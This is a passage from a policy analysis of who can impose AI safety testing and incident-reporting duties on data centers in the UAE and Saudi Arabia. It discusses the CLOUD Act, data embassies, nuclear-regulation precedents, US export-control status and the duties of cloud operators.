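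The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018 but never decided who was right. Congress passed the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act on 23 March, and on 17 April the justices threw out the appeals ruling and declared the case moot in an unsigned three-page opinion (Howe, *Justices officially declare Microsoft email case moot*, 2018). The new provision, in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, requires a provider to disclose communications and customer records in its "possession, custody, or control", whether they are inside or outside the United States.

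Under the CLOUD Act, a US operator that controls a log stored in Abu Dhabi cannot refuse a valid American warrant on the ground that the log is abroad. The act did not settle what happens when a foreign law forbids the disclosure. The Microsoft case could not have settled that either, because nobody in it claimed that Irish law forbade disclosure.

The CLOUD Act gives providers a limited right to object when a US demand for data conflicts with foreign law. Under the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, a provider has 14 days to ask a court to cancel or change a demand for the contents of messages. The customer must be a foreigner living outside the United States, and compliance must risk breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government". The court weighs the interests of both countries, the penalties that the provider or its employees would face, and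 whether investigators could get the information another way. A government qualifies only if it has a data agreement with the United States and gives providers similar rights in return. Only Britain and Australia had such agreements by March 2026, according to Daskal's *Unpacking and Updating the CLOUD Act* (2026). DFRLab's *Sovereignty without borders* (2026) reports that talks with the European Union are frozen. An operator in Abu Dhabi would have to rely on comity, an older doctrine under which judges weigh foreign interests case by case. In 2018 Daskal could find no provider that had used it against a warrant of this kind.

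Even without a conflict, the CLOUD Act would be poorly suited to incident reporting. The authorities can use it only once they know enough to ask for something. They generally need a warrant for the contents of messages and usually need a court order or subpoena for other records, so they would not learn about an accident that only the operator had noticed. The act is also limited to communications and customer records. These probably include requests to a model and its answers, but a court would have to decide whether they include model weights or a developer's test results. One provision would help after an accident by letting the authorities ask a provider to preserve records for 90 days, and for another 90 if they renew the request. This would prevent routine deletion during a legal dispute.

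A standing duty to report would also leave less time for a conflict to reach a court. A provider that receives a warrant has two weeks to object, whereas the operator in the invented case has three days to choose which law to break. Legislators could avoid much of this conflict by requiring a first report to give only the time, the model, the kind of attack and the system attacked, and not what the officials had typed. The hypothetical Emirati ban would not cover most of those facts, but it would still cover a report that revealed what the department was doing. Investigators would also want the full record later.

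The conflict can also run the other way, because US law already forbids American providers to give the contents of communications to foreign governments, even when those governments are investigating their own citizens for a local crime. Foreign governments must instead ask through a mutual legal assistance treaty or another diplomatic request. Daskal cites an official review from 2013 that found these requests took about ten months on average. If an Emirati investigator wanted messages connected to an accident in Abu Dhabi, US law could bar a US operator from handing them over. An agreement under the CLOUD Act would remove the delay, but the US Attorney General would first have to certify that the UAE gives robust protection to privacy and civil liberties, which would be difficult.

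### American officers at Abu Dhabi airport

States can avoid these conflicts by agreeing in advance whose rules apply and who may enforce them. The UAE and the United States have done this for American border controls. Under their agreement, US officers have carried out customs, immigration and agricultural inspections of US-bound passengers in Abu Dhabi since 24 January 2014 (U.S. Customs and Border Protection, 2014). The airport still offers the service, according to Zayed International Airport's *USCBP Pre-Clearance*.

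A senior customs official told Congress that American officers in Abu Dhabi would wear uniforms, could search people and baggage, and would have broader authority than at any other preclearance site (House Committee on Foreign Affairs, *The Abu Dhabi Pre-Clearance Facility*, 2013). He expected the UAE to repay about 85 percent of the cost. The money goes into a general fund for the American agency, so the officers' jobs do not depend on Abu Dhabi. A safety inspectorate that relied on Gulf money would need a similar arrangement.

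The UAE, as host, negotiated the terms. Ted Poe, who chaired the subcommittee that held the hearing, said that the United States had first asked for Dubai, which American airlines served, but that the UAE refused and suggested Abu Dhabi, the base of its state-owned carrier Etihad. The United States in turn obtained written guarantees of equal access for its own airlines.

So the sovereignty problem can be solved, even for searches by uniformed foreigners. But the UAE gave up less at the airport than it would in a data center. The passengers want to enter the United States, which could have searched them on arrival in New York anyway. AI inspectors would examine work that might never touch American territory, some of it for Emirati ministries. People can also avoid the airport controls. Brad Sherman, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, pointed out that a terrorist could fly through Frankfurt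 or Lagos instead. A developer that disliked inspections at one campus could likewise move its work to another country, usually more easily than a passenger can change routes.

### Data embassies

A data embassy is a data center in one country that is under the legal jurisdiction and control of another, according to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*. Estonia and Luxembourg made the first such arrangement in 2017. If the Gulf states offered the same to the United States, American law could in principle govern a data center in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* mentioned such proposals in 2025 but could not establish whether US officials had adopted any of them.

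Saudi Arabia has made the most far-reaching proposal to let foreign law govern data centers on its territory. In April 2025 its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law, under which data embassies would host a foreign entity's data, applications, infrastructure and services under a foreign country's laws (Clyde & Co, *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction*, 2025). The draft provides for Private, Extended and Virtual Hubs. Only the guest country may operate a Private Hub, according to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025), so that type would not suit Humain's clusters or a zone AWS runs commercially.

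The law was still a draft in May 2026, a year after the consultation closed, and despite its name it does not regulate AI systems or the governance of models, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*. It could still impose safety duties indirectly. The words "applications" and "services" are broad enough to include a model that answers customers' requests, so if the guest country required developers to report accidents, that rule might apply inside the hub. The draft would then settle whose law applied, but not who could enter the building to check compliance.

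The Emirati scheme comes from a company, G42, which announced a "Digital Embassies" framework in January 2026. The framework is supposed to let a nation keep full legal authority over its data and systems wherever the machines are (Middle East AI News, *G42 introduces framework for cross-border sovereign AI*). G42 can promise to follow its customers' instructions, but it cannot promise that Emirati courts or police will stay out, because only the state can give up that power. India and the UAE have discussed a digital embassy between governments, but an Indian official said the two sides might still have to work out a regulatory framework, according to New Kerala. As of mid-2026, neither Gulf state appears to have a general law in force that would give effect to a foreign country's AI rules inside a local data center.

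### The sovereignty objection

Suppose the United States did not wait for an agreement and simply required its cloud companies to monitor models in Abu Dhabi and report accidents to Washington. An Emirati official could object as follows:

1. A state has the right to decide which rules govern conduct on its territory, and another state may govern that conduct only with its free consent.
2. The American duty governs conduct in Abu Dhabi. It determines what the machines record about Emirati customers, including ministries, and who reads the record.
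3. The UAE has agreed to terms about chips and access to computing power. No published text shows that it has agreed to this.
4. The operator's American nationality does not make up for the missing consent, because much of the burden falls on people who are not American and have no vote there.
5. The United States therefore has no right to impose the duty without a further agreement.

The worry behind the second premise is reasonable. Microsoft told the French Senate in June 2025 that it could not guarantee to keep data beyond the reach of American legal process, according to Balsillie Papers' *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?* (2026). Abu Dhabi should not expect a guarantee that France, a nuclear-armed G7 member, could not get.

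The first premise overstates existing law. States routinely regulate their own companies abroad, and the UAE also regulates foreign ones. Its child safety law, in force since January 2026, covers digital platforms that target users in the country even if they operate from elsewhere (Latham & Watkins, *UAE's Child Digital Safety Law*). The UAE could answer that its law protects people at home, while the American duty reaches people in Abu Dhabi. This distinction is fair, but it is weaker when the accident harms a hospital in Ohio.

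The objection has more force against some duties than others. If OpenAI tests a model in California before sending the weights abroad, the second premise is hardly true, because the conduct takes place in California. The objection applies much better to continuous monitoring of Emirati users, and better still to on-site inspection. Even where the law permits the rule, the objection deserves weight as a political complaint. Ryngaert notes that critics see something colonial in rich countries' use of their markets to regulate everyone else. He also finds that other states have protested less than one might expect, perhaps because many of these rules serve shared interests and some make exceptions for local law. A duty to warn hospitals about a dangerous model could serve such an interest, and legislators could add an exception for local law.

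Americans usually dispute the third premise by arguing that the UAE chose to import controlled chips, knew they came with conditions, and therefore accepted those conditions. This argument seems right for chip security, but it doesn't work for safety duties because the published terms contain none. The United States could fix this by writing safety duties into the next agreement and asking the UAE to sign it.

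A critic may answer that such a signature would mean little, because a buyer cannot really refuse when one country controls nearly the whole supply. In 2025 Just Security called the United States "the only game in town" for large-scale AI hardware. Analysts told Computer Weekly that the Saudi hub law was a way to get chips that Washington was then withholding, so even the offer of foreign jurisdiction was partly made in exchange for chips. The pressure extends beyond chips. Geist (2026) argues that the United States uses the CLOUD Act to claim access to data everywhere and trade policy to punish countries that try to move their data out of reach.

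This reply is strong for a small state that needs a few thousand chips and has little to offer in return. It is weaker for the UAE, which has money and electricity that American companies want, and which got its way over the airport. Once the data centers are built, the US may also come to depend on the UAE, which could then set the terms. Brookings warns that host states could gain leverage over American decisions if much of the US industry came to rely on sites that are expensive to leave.

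How willingly a host government consented also matters in practice, because safety duties need years of cooperation from whoever controls the site. A government that signed only to get the chips has less reason to cooperate after they arrive. It could delay visas for inspectors or declare the logs a state secret. According to Just Security, a Gulf state might one day even try to seize the chips.

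## Binding the host government

The sovereignty objection mostly disappears if the host government takes on the duty itself. In a treaty, the UAE could promise that nobody will run a frontier model on its territory without adequate tests and that companies there will report accidents. Other states could then hold it to the promise. The case for this arrangement has three premises:

1. Only the host government can license, inspect and close every facility on its soil.
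2. Its law covers national developers that no American company serves.
3. A state's promise outlasts a contract between companies.

If these hold, a duty on the host government would cover more sites, and for longer, than a duty on any company.

### Licenses, national developers and lasting promises

The UAE can license and close facilities without anyone's permission. An Emirati authority could forbid companies to run a frontier model without a license and have the police close a data hall that broke the rule. But closing the hall would not stop the developer from serving the same model from Texas. Licensing is more useful than closure because it puts the burden of proof on the applicant. Even an authority that could not test a model itself could refuse a license until it saw test results.

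The point about national developers applies best to Humain, whose planned Nvidia clusters have no US cloud operator. Saudi Arabia had developed eight large language models by 2025, five of them "world-leading", according to Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) figures in Arab News' *Saudi Arabia ranks third globally in AI model development*. The government gave the models that rating itself, and probably none of the eight is a frontier model. The UAE has moved away from the frontier. Its state-run Technology Innovation Institute (TII) first competed with the largest language models, then turned to smaller, specialised ones, as Faisal Al Bannai, an adviser to the Emirati president, explained in Khaleej Times' *UAE official calls for independent AI safety checks amid rapid advances* (2026).

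Host law would mostly close a gap that does not exist yet but could open quickly. The 35,000 chips that Washington authorized for Humain in 2025 are enough to train a large model, and Humain could also fine-tune a strong open-weight model developed elsewhere. The United States can set conditions as long as Humain needs a license for each purchase, but Saudi law would bind the company even if it never bought another chip.

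Promises between states can last a long time. The UAE and the United States signed a 30-year nuclear cooperation agreement in 2009, and it has survived three changes of American president. A duty on the UAE would also survive the sale of G42, which may be a US company by next April. But states do break promises, as the United States did when it left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, three years after concluding it. How long a promise lasts depends heavily on its form, and the two governments have published only short frameworks and announcements on AI, which are easier to abandon than a treaty.

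### Nuclear power as a model

Nuclear plants resemble AI campuses in that a company runs dangerous technology, often designed abroad, and an accident can harm people in other countries. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety gives the license holder prime responsibility for a plant's safety and requires the state to ensure that the license holder meets it, by setting rules, inspecting the plant and, if necessary, revoking the license. License holders must report significant incidents to the national regulator in good time. The regulator must have enough authority, skill and money, and must be effectively separate from any body that promotes nuclear power. Both the UAE and Saudi Arabia have joined the convention.

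An AI treaty on this pattern would let the UAE leave model testing to a licensed company, which would run the tests or get them from the developer and be responsible for them under Emirati law. The UAE would be responsible to other states for its licensing and supervision, which are much easier for a host government than testing.

The UAE built its nuclear regulator from almost nothing. A federal law of 2009 created the Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation, whose first director general, William Travers, had been a senior official of the American nuclear regulator. The reactors at Barakah are a Korean design, so the authority drew on the Korean regulator's review of the plant they were modelled on and concentrated its own work on the differences. It licensed construction in 2012 but did not let the first reactor operate until February 2020, about three years after the original start date.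 The delay is only modest evidence that an Emirati regulator can make a state company wait, because the operating company, which is mostly state-owned, also needed time to train its staff.

The UAE's 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States shows that it will accept strict terms. It gave up uranium enrichment and the reprocessing of spent fuel on its territory, the two activities that can yield material for a bomb. Before American exports could begin, it also had to bring into force a protocol giving the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wider inspection rights. In return, the United States promised terms no less favourable than those it gives any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East, and the UAE may ask for new talks if one of those states gets a better deal. An AI agreement would probably need a similar clause, because the UAE would not want to license models strictly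 and lose customers to Saudi Arabia and Qatar. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* already cites the nuclear agreement as part of the country's "track record of trust" with American technology.

The comparison with nuclear power fails in several places, most obviously because no international agency has the right to inspect AI data centers as the IAEA inspects nuclear plants. But the IAEA's compulsory inspections are meant to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. Its safety experts come only when a state invites them, and the parties to the 1994 convention review one another's reports at a meeting every three years. Foreign oversight of nuclear power is therefore much stricter about diversion than about accidents. The published Gulf terms on chips have the same imbalance, and negotiators who copied the 2009 agreement would reproduce it.

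There is also no agreed safety standard for frontier models. The IAEA publishes detailed standards for reactors, which a new regulator can adopt. But a model's score on even a single cyber test depends on how much computing the tester pays for, so an Emirati official judging whether a test was adequate would have little to compare it with. A developer can also change a model every few weeks and copy it to another site overnight, while a reactor stays in one place. And because a reactor has one operator but a data center campus can have several companies, the treaty would have to specify which of them needed the license. The UAE had more than ten years between its nuclear law and its first operating reactor, whereas frontier models are already running in the country.

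### Due diligence and state-owned companies

General international law already places some duties on a host government. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in the Corfu Channel, in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice held in 1949 that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships. The court said that no state may knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. Lawyers now call this the duty of due diligence. It requires reasonable effort, so a state does not breach it merely because harm occurred.

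Later judges explained what the effort involves. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over a factory on a shared river, the court required states to adopt suitable rules and enforce them vigilantly against public and private operators. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea added that the standard is higher for riskier activities and can rise with new scientific knowledge. Both points would support an argument that the UAE must supervise frontier models more closely as their abilities grow.

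In the hospital case, the duty would probably begin when another government told the UAE that an attack was coming from a data center on UAE territory. The UAE would then have to take reasonable steps to stop it. It is much less clear whether the UAE would have to look for dangerous models beforehand. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an unofficial but influential study of the law on cyber operations, reports that most of its experts rejected a general duty to prevent attacks by monitoring networks. Some governments, including Israel's, doubt that due diligence is binding in cyberspace at all. Existing law therefore supports a duty to stop an attack far better than a duty to test models, which a treaty would have to add.

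The duty is also hard to enforce. The hospital could not bring the claim, because the duty is owed to the hospital's government. That government could sue in the International Court of Justice only if the UAE agreed, and neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia has accepted the court's compulsory jurisdiction.

A different rule determines when a company's conduct counts as the state's own. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, it does if the law has given the company governmental powers and it was using them, or if it was acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. State ownership alone is not enough. If Humain carelessly ran a dangerous model for a bank, the mistake would be Humain's, but if the Saudi interior ministry told it to keep the model running during an attack, the state would be responsible for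 the result. A ministry's own use of the model would count as the state's conduct without any such instruction.

G42 shows how hard this is to apply. Suppose that Sheikh Tahnoun, who controls the company and is also the UAE's national security adviser, tells its engineers to ignore a warning. The decision may be commercial if he spoke as the company's controlling figure, but it is a state instruction if he spoke as national security adviser, and outsiders would rarely be able to find out which. A treaty could avoid the problem by making the UAE responsible for supervision regardless of who owned the company or who gave the order.

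### Who could test a model in the Gulf

The UAE has had a National AI Test and Validation Lab since May 2026. The government's Cyber Security Council runs it with the US network company Cisco and the software company Open Innovation AI, according to WAM's *UAE Cyber Security Council, Cisco, Open Innovation AI establish national AI test* (2026). The lab checks models and agents for jailbreaks, data leaks, tampered weights and risky use of tools, and awards a national certification mark to those that pass. It serves government bodies, banks, hospitals, energy companies, and local developers who want to show that their products meet national requirements.

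This body is already running tests, and several of them check safeguards in ways a licensing authority would need. But its main purpose is to protect the organizations that use AI. The announcement does not mention measuring whether a model could help someone attack an outside network or make a biological weapon, which is the test needed in the hospital case. The founders expect to analyse tens of thousands of agents a year, which suggests automated checks. A thorough evaluation of one frontier model, by contrast, can take a team of specialists weeks.

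TII has deeper technical knowledge because it has trained large models. It also works on AI safety and evaluation, according to Computer Weekly's *Falcon and beyond*, and is developing AgentGuard, a set of filters meant to stop agents from taking forbidden actions. TII might supply the specialists for an Emirati testing institute, although its move to smaller models means fewer of them will have recent experience with the largest ones.

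Saudi Arabia has mostly produced guidance. *Saudi Arabia strengthens AI governance with unified risk framework* (Elshaeri, 2026) reports that SDAIA's National AI Risk Management Framework gives agencies and companies a common method to identify, assess, treat and monitor risks. The framework covers large language models but sets no benchmarks or rules for testing them, according to Gowling WLG's *What Saudi Arabia's AI risk management framework means for organisations*. SDAIA and more than ten other institutions developed the BALSAM index, which has been used to evaluate 20 Arabic-language models, so the kingdom has people who can test models. In July the National Cybersecurity Authority, which has a mandate to monitor compliance with what it issues, asked for comments on AI cybersecurity guidelines (*NCA Launches Public Consultation on “AI Cybersecurity Guidelines”*, 2026). In February the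 kingdom also joined the Global Partnership on AI, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia joins global AI alliance* (2026). The partnership is a policy forum hosted by the OECD, separate from the network of testing institutes to which AISI belongs.

On this evidence, neither country could independently check a developer's claims about a frontier model today. The UAE is closer because it has a working lab and a state institute that has built large models. But Atlantic Council's *The new playbook for AI leadership* lists reliance on foreign staff and "incipient regulatory coherence" among the country's weaknesses.

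Relying on foreign staff is probably the smaller problem, since the nuclear regulator also began with them and used another country's review. An AI regulator could similarly accept a CAISI or AISI evaluation of a model and test only what had changed locally, such as the filters or the fine-tuning. But it would need the full results to meet the UAE's duty to the US, and the US government might refuse to share findings about dangerous abilities.

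### The state as owner, customer and regulator

The CNN journalist Becky Anderson asked Al Bannai in October about checks and balances in a country where the government can be investor, regulator, customer and builder at once. He acknowledged the tension but said nobody would wait for a perfect formula. This is a fair argument against delay, but it does not answer her question. His own job is a small example of the problem, since he is secretary general of the council that oversees TII, which both builds models and works on evaluating them.

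The conflict extends to foreign models. The November agreements with OpenAI followed a meeting between Sam Altman and Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, Abu Dhabi's crown prince and chair of its Executive Council, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026). An official who found a serious fault in OpenAI's model would have to recommend suspending a service the crown prince had endorsed. UAE investors also own stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, as EnterpriseAM notes, so a suspension could cost the country money both as a customer and as an investor.

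The Emirati state already regulates its own company in nuclear power. It owns most of the operator of the Barakah plant and runs the authority that licenses it. A treaty required the regulator to be separate from the operator, and a panel of foreign experts under Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, published regular reviews of the program for several years. Nobody has announced a comparable panel for AI. One would be cheap to set up, and its reports would give other governments some independent evidence about whether an Emirati regulator was willing to act against G42.

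### American models the host cannot inspect

An Emirati official might also object that the UAE would be answering for models it did not make and cannot examine, which seems unfair. Al Bannai has said that a country that cannot control a model's weights is "a hostage to someone else giving you a black box".

The objection succeeds against a duty to guarantee that models are safe, but it is much weaker against a duty to supervise them. The UAE could meet that duty by refusing to admit a model until the developer had supplied test results and named someone in the country to report accidents. Aviation authorities do something similar when they accept a foreign aircraft based on certification from the maker's home country.

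If the host government refused, the developer might withhold its best model, as Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from Britain, and the government's own services might then run on an older one. The UAE could bargain here too, but a smaller host might have to accept whatever it was offered.

### Immunity from suit

Victims would find it hard to sue a host government that failed in its duty. In American courts, the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 protects foreign states from most claims, with exceptions for commercial activity and for some injuries in the United States. Licensing and inspecting data centers is government work, so the commercial exception would probably not apply. The injury exception is narrow. In 2017 a federal appeals court dismissed a Maryland man's suit accusing Ethiopia of infecting his computer with spyware, because the wrong had not occurred entirely in the United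 States. A hospital in Ohio that sued the UAE over poor supervision of a data center in Abu Dhabi would face the same difficulty.

State-owned companies have less protection. Selling computing power is a commercial activity, so a court could hear a claim against Humain if its conduct had a direct effect in the United States. G42 might have no immunity, depending on how much of it the state directly owns.

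Immunity is therefore a good reason not to make the host government the only party that answers to victims, but a weaker reason to exempt it from duties altogether. Immunity stops a court from hearing a case, but the state still has its obligations to other states. The UAE could also waive immunity in the treaty or agree to a claims procedure, and the rules on nuclear liability offer one model.

### What export status can still enforce

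Because courts are of little use, American control over chips is the most likely means of holding the UAE to a promise. The United States loosened that control in July 2026, when BIS moved the UAE to Country Group A:5, the list of Washington's closest partners in export control (*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, Federal Register, 2026). Most companies in the UAE still need a license for advanced chips. The table lists the exceptions and also covers Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), which allows exports of other sensitive goods, including some military items, without individual licenses.

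| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips without a license | Other goods under STA | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027, unless they become US companies or BIS renews approval |
| Eight US companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| Other companies, including other state-owned ones | No, unless BIS approves them | No, unless BIS approves them | Not applicable |

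Even when the buyer is on the list, Egan, Leiter and colleagues, in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, advise exporters to verify that the final recipient and every end user have approval. Separate license requirements for forbidden uses and users still apply. A company that wants to join the list must ask BIS for an advisory opinion, and the commerce secretary decides within 30 days after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. The criteria are US national security and foreign policy, including the applicant's record of compliance. BIS has given no guidance on what an application must contain, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE*. The rule does not require anyone to test a model or report an accident.

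The end dates for chip access complicate imposing a duty on the host government. The UAE government's own access has no end date, while G42's expires in April. American negotiators who want something from the UAE must therefore either threaten G42 or reopen the rule. Reopening it would be legally simple. BIS issued the rule without public notice or comment, under an exemption for export controls, and it took effect four days before publication. BIS could add a condition just as quickly.

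Whether Washington would carry out a threat to stop chip exports is more doubtful. The UAE has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, fought beside it against Iran, and hosts its forces. At a meeting in March, American officials called their commitments on chips "ironclad", subject to "demonstrable security compliance", according to the press release reprinted by UAE Preferred. Sheikh Tahnoun and others also agreed in January 2025 to invest $500 million in a Trump family cryptocurrency company, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Democrats say this gives the president a conflict of interest, which the White House denies. Chips already in the UAE would keep working if exports stopped, so a halt would affect only expansion and replacement.

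EnterpriseAM's experts offer three explanations for the April deadline: it lets Washington respond if technology leaks to China, it gives negotiators something to trade, or it prepares the way for an American stake in G42. None of these explanations involves model safety. The deadline is still the best opportunity to add a safety duty soon, because BIS has to decide anyway. It could renew G42's approval on condition that the company reports serious incidents and hosts only models with documented tests. Chavez describes a precedent in the Biden administration's Data Center Validated End-User program, which cleared operators in advance under strict compliance terms.

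A condition of that kind would bind G42 but not the government. To bind the government, the two countries could put the duty in a new agreement. They could then make the agencies' place on the list depend on a working Emirati licensing law, much as nuclear exports had to wait for the inspection protocol. The working group that met in March could negotiate this, since part of its purpose is to "establish clear expectations". Emirati officials at the meeting stressed their "sovereign decision-making", so they would probably want to write the law themselves.

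Morgan Lewis expects the US rule upgrading the UAE's export control status to become the template for other Gulf states (*BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status*, 2026). If Saudi Arabia receives the same status on the same terms, Washington will have given up control over each of Humain's purchases before asking for any safety duty in return.

### G42's common operating picture

G42 has proposed a monitoring system that could help a safety regulator, although the company designed it for export control. In February 2026 G42 announced that it intends to build a "common operating picture" that would continuously show where its American-designed chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. It also plans to use cryptography to track computing down to individual tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The day after the announcement, Jacob Helberg, the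 US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a House committee that the system was a voluntary pilot to assure American policymakers that nobody was using the clusters improperly (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*).

It is uncertain how much of the system works. In March G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" it. The UAE Embassy now describes a pilot that uses cryptography to track every token and workload, but neither G42 nor the two governments appear to have published results.

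In the hospital case, such a system would show investigators which customer was using a cluster at the time of the attack, much as know-your-customer records would. It would probably not have raised an alarm, because a token count cannot distinguish a poem from instructions to break into a network. The record also would not show whether anyone had tested the model.

The monitoring system could be more useful for safety if it checked that the cluster was running the same model weights that testers had examined. Testers could record a hash of the weights, which is a short code calculated from the file, and the system could compare it with the hash of the weights on the cluster. Any change to the file changes the hash, so a fine-tuned copy would show up as untested. The check would miss changes to the filters and tools around the model. G42 has spoken of verifying the "integrity" and "origin"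 of workloads, which might include such a check, but it has not announced one.

The pilot would make it hard for G42, the UAE's leading AI company, or the Emirati government to argue that all outside monitoring is unacceptable, because G42 has offered American officials a continuous view of its clusters and the government advertises the offer. However, the system covers only G42's own infrastructure, and G42 can withdraw because the pilot is voluntary. An Emirati regulator with a duty to report accidents would need access to the same records, but the published descriptions provide for access by American partners and do not mention a safety regulator in the UAE.

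## Binding the US cloud operator

G42 can leave its monitoring pilot at any time. If Congress ordered Microsoft and Oracle to keep similar records for the machines they run in Abu Dhabi, they would have less choice, because a US court could fine the parent companies without sending anyone to the UAE. The cloud operator also works in the data center every day and can cut off a customer within minutes. A US court could fine an American developer just as easily, but the developer's engineers may never touch the machines, and a company that publishes an open-weight model may not know who is running it or where.

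Because the operator usually knows much more about its customers than about their models, proposals for operator duties tend to treat it like a bank. A bank is not held responsible for its customers' crimes, but it has to know who they are, keep records, report suspicious payments and sometimes freeze an account.

### Securing, recording, verifying and enforcing

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest argument for such duties. Training and serving the most advanced models takes tens of thousands of chips, which developers often rent from a handful of large companies. Governments otherwise depend on developers' own reports, which may be unreliable. The paper proposes that the companies providing the computing power act as intermediaries by keeping records, checking customers' identities and refusing service to some of them, much as airlines do with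 passengers. These duties would supplement the rules for developers.

The paper names four capacities. The table applies them to the acts of testing and reporting.

| Capacity | What the operator does | Use in safety testing | Use in incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing | Protects the building, the network and the weights | Keeps intruders from stealing or altering a tested model | Detects break-ins and theft of weights |
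| Record keeping | Records who used how much computing power, and when | Reveals a large training run, so that officials can ask for test results | Preserves logs; links an incident to a customer |
| Verifying | Checks identities and some facts about the customer's work | Checks that a model has a required license | Compares a developer's account with the usage records |
| Enforcing | Limits or cuts off computing power | Refuses to run a model without a required license | Stops a model that is causing harm |

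Heim and colleagues argue that operators could do much of this, including distinguishing training from inference, using information they already collect for billing and maintenance, without reading anything confidential.

But the operator cannot currently find out whether the customer ran a particular safety evaluation without access to the customer's code and data. In the hospital case, Microsoft could confirm who had rented the machines and for how long, but not whether anyone had tested the model's ability to break into a network. The paper suggests that "confidential computing" may eventually help, using hardware that would let a customer prove certain facts about a program without revealing the program or its data. This technology still needs research, and proof that a test took place would not show that the test was good.

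The proposal is also weaker for everyday use of models than for training them. It covers companies that rent out hardware for customers to use as they wish, but not services that give access to a finished model, although Heim and colleagues note that the same capacities could help with those services. Abu Dhabi's officials use OpenAI's models through such a service.

### How many foreign data centers US companies run

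A duty on US operators matters more if they run most of the world's computing power. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how much US operators run outside the United States in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*. In 2024 the researchers searched for projects in 193 countries with Perplexity, an AI search tool, and used ordinary searches and industry databases where it found nothing clear. After reviewing the data by hand, they identified 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth about $360 billion. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data center or provided cloud services from it.

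| Operator | All projects | All projects, by value | AI projects | AI projects, by value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Company from the host country, if neither US nor Chinese | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | About 0% | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

US companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects, but these include many of the most expensive. Their exact share by value is uncertain because some projects have no known operator (last row). It is 48 percent if US companies run none of those projects and 84 percent if they run all of them. For AI projects the range is 56 to 81 percent. So a duty on US operators would probably reach more than half of the foreign AI capacity in the sample, but would miss at least 19 percent of it.

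The sample is rough. It relies on public announcements, which are scarce for China and for sensitive projects. Richardson and colleagues use investment as a stand-in for computing power, though land and labour costs vary by country. They stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, before the announcements of Stargate UAE and the Humain clusters. They also define "operator" more broadly than this section does. They include Equinix, which mainly rents out space and power for other companies' machines and would have few of the logs that an incident report needs.

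Saudi Arabia is one of five countries where the study found both US and Chinese operators. A Saudi customer who disliked American monitoring could move to a Chinese cloud more easily than a customer in the 26 countries where all the investment with a known US or Chinese operator was American. Heim and colleagues expect the same problem on a larger scale, and argue that operator duties will fail if AI work can move to a country without such duties.

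### Two abandoned schemes

For years, US export controls did not cover cloud services. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing capacity was not an export, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could therefore rent one in Malaysia.

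In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required US cloud companies to verify who their foreign customers were and make their foreign resellers do the same. The companies would also have had to tell the department within 15 days of learning that a foreign customer was training a large model that could be used in cyberattacks. This reporting requirement came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and the department seems never to have finished the rule.

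Under the proposal, officials would have learned that training was under way and could then have asked about tests. But it applied only to foreign customers. Microsoft would have had to report a model that G42 trained on its machines in Abu Dhabi, but not a more dangerous one that OpenAI trained at the same site. Heim and colleagues recommended extending the records to domestic customers for this reason. The distinction is irrelevant to a safety duty, since a model is no less dangerous when its developer is American.

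The second scheme began in October 2024, when BIS extended its validated end-user program to data centers. An operator that met strict physical and cyber security standards in advance could receive chips under one general authorization instead of many separate licenses, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* explains. Three months later BIS divided the program in two. Companies from the United States and certain allies could seek a single approval to build almost anywhere, and others could seek approval to build in particular places, up to a set size.

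One reason for the division was that different parties may own a data center, guard it, own its chips, secure its software and use its computing power, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). American officials had therefore already recognized that "the data center" is too vague a term for assigning legal duties. They could have required documented model tests or incident reports as a condition of approval, and operators would have had a commercial reason to accept. BIS abolished the data center program in November 2026, though the general program for validated end users remains.

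### The remote-access rule of November 2026

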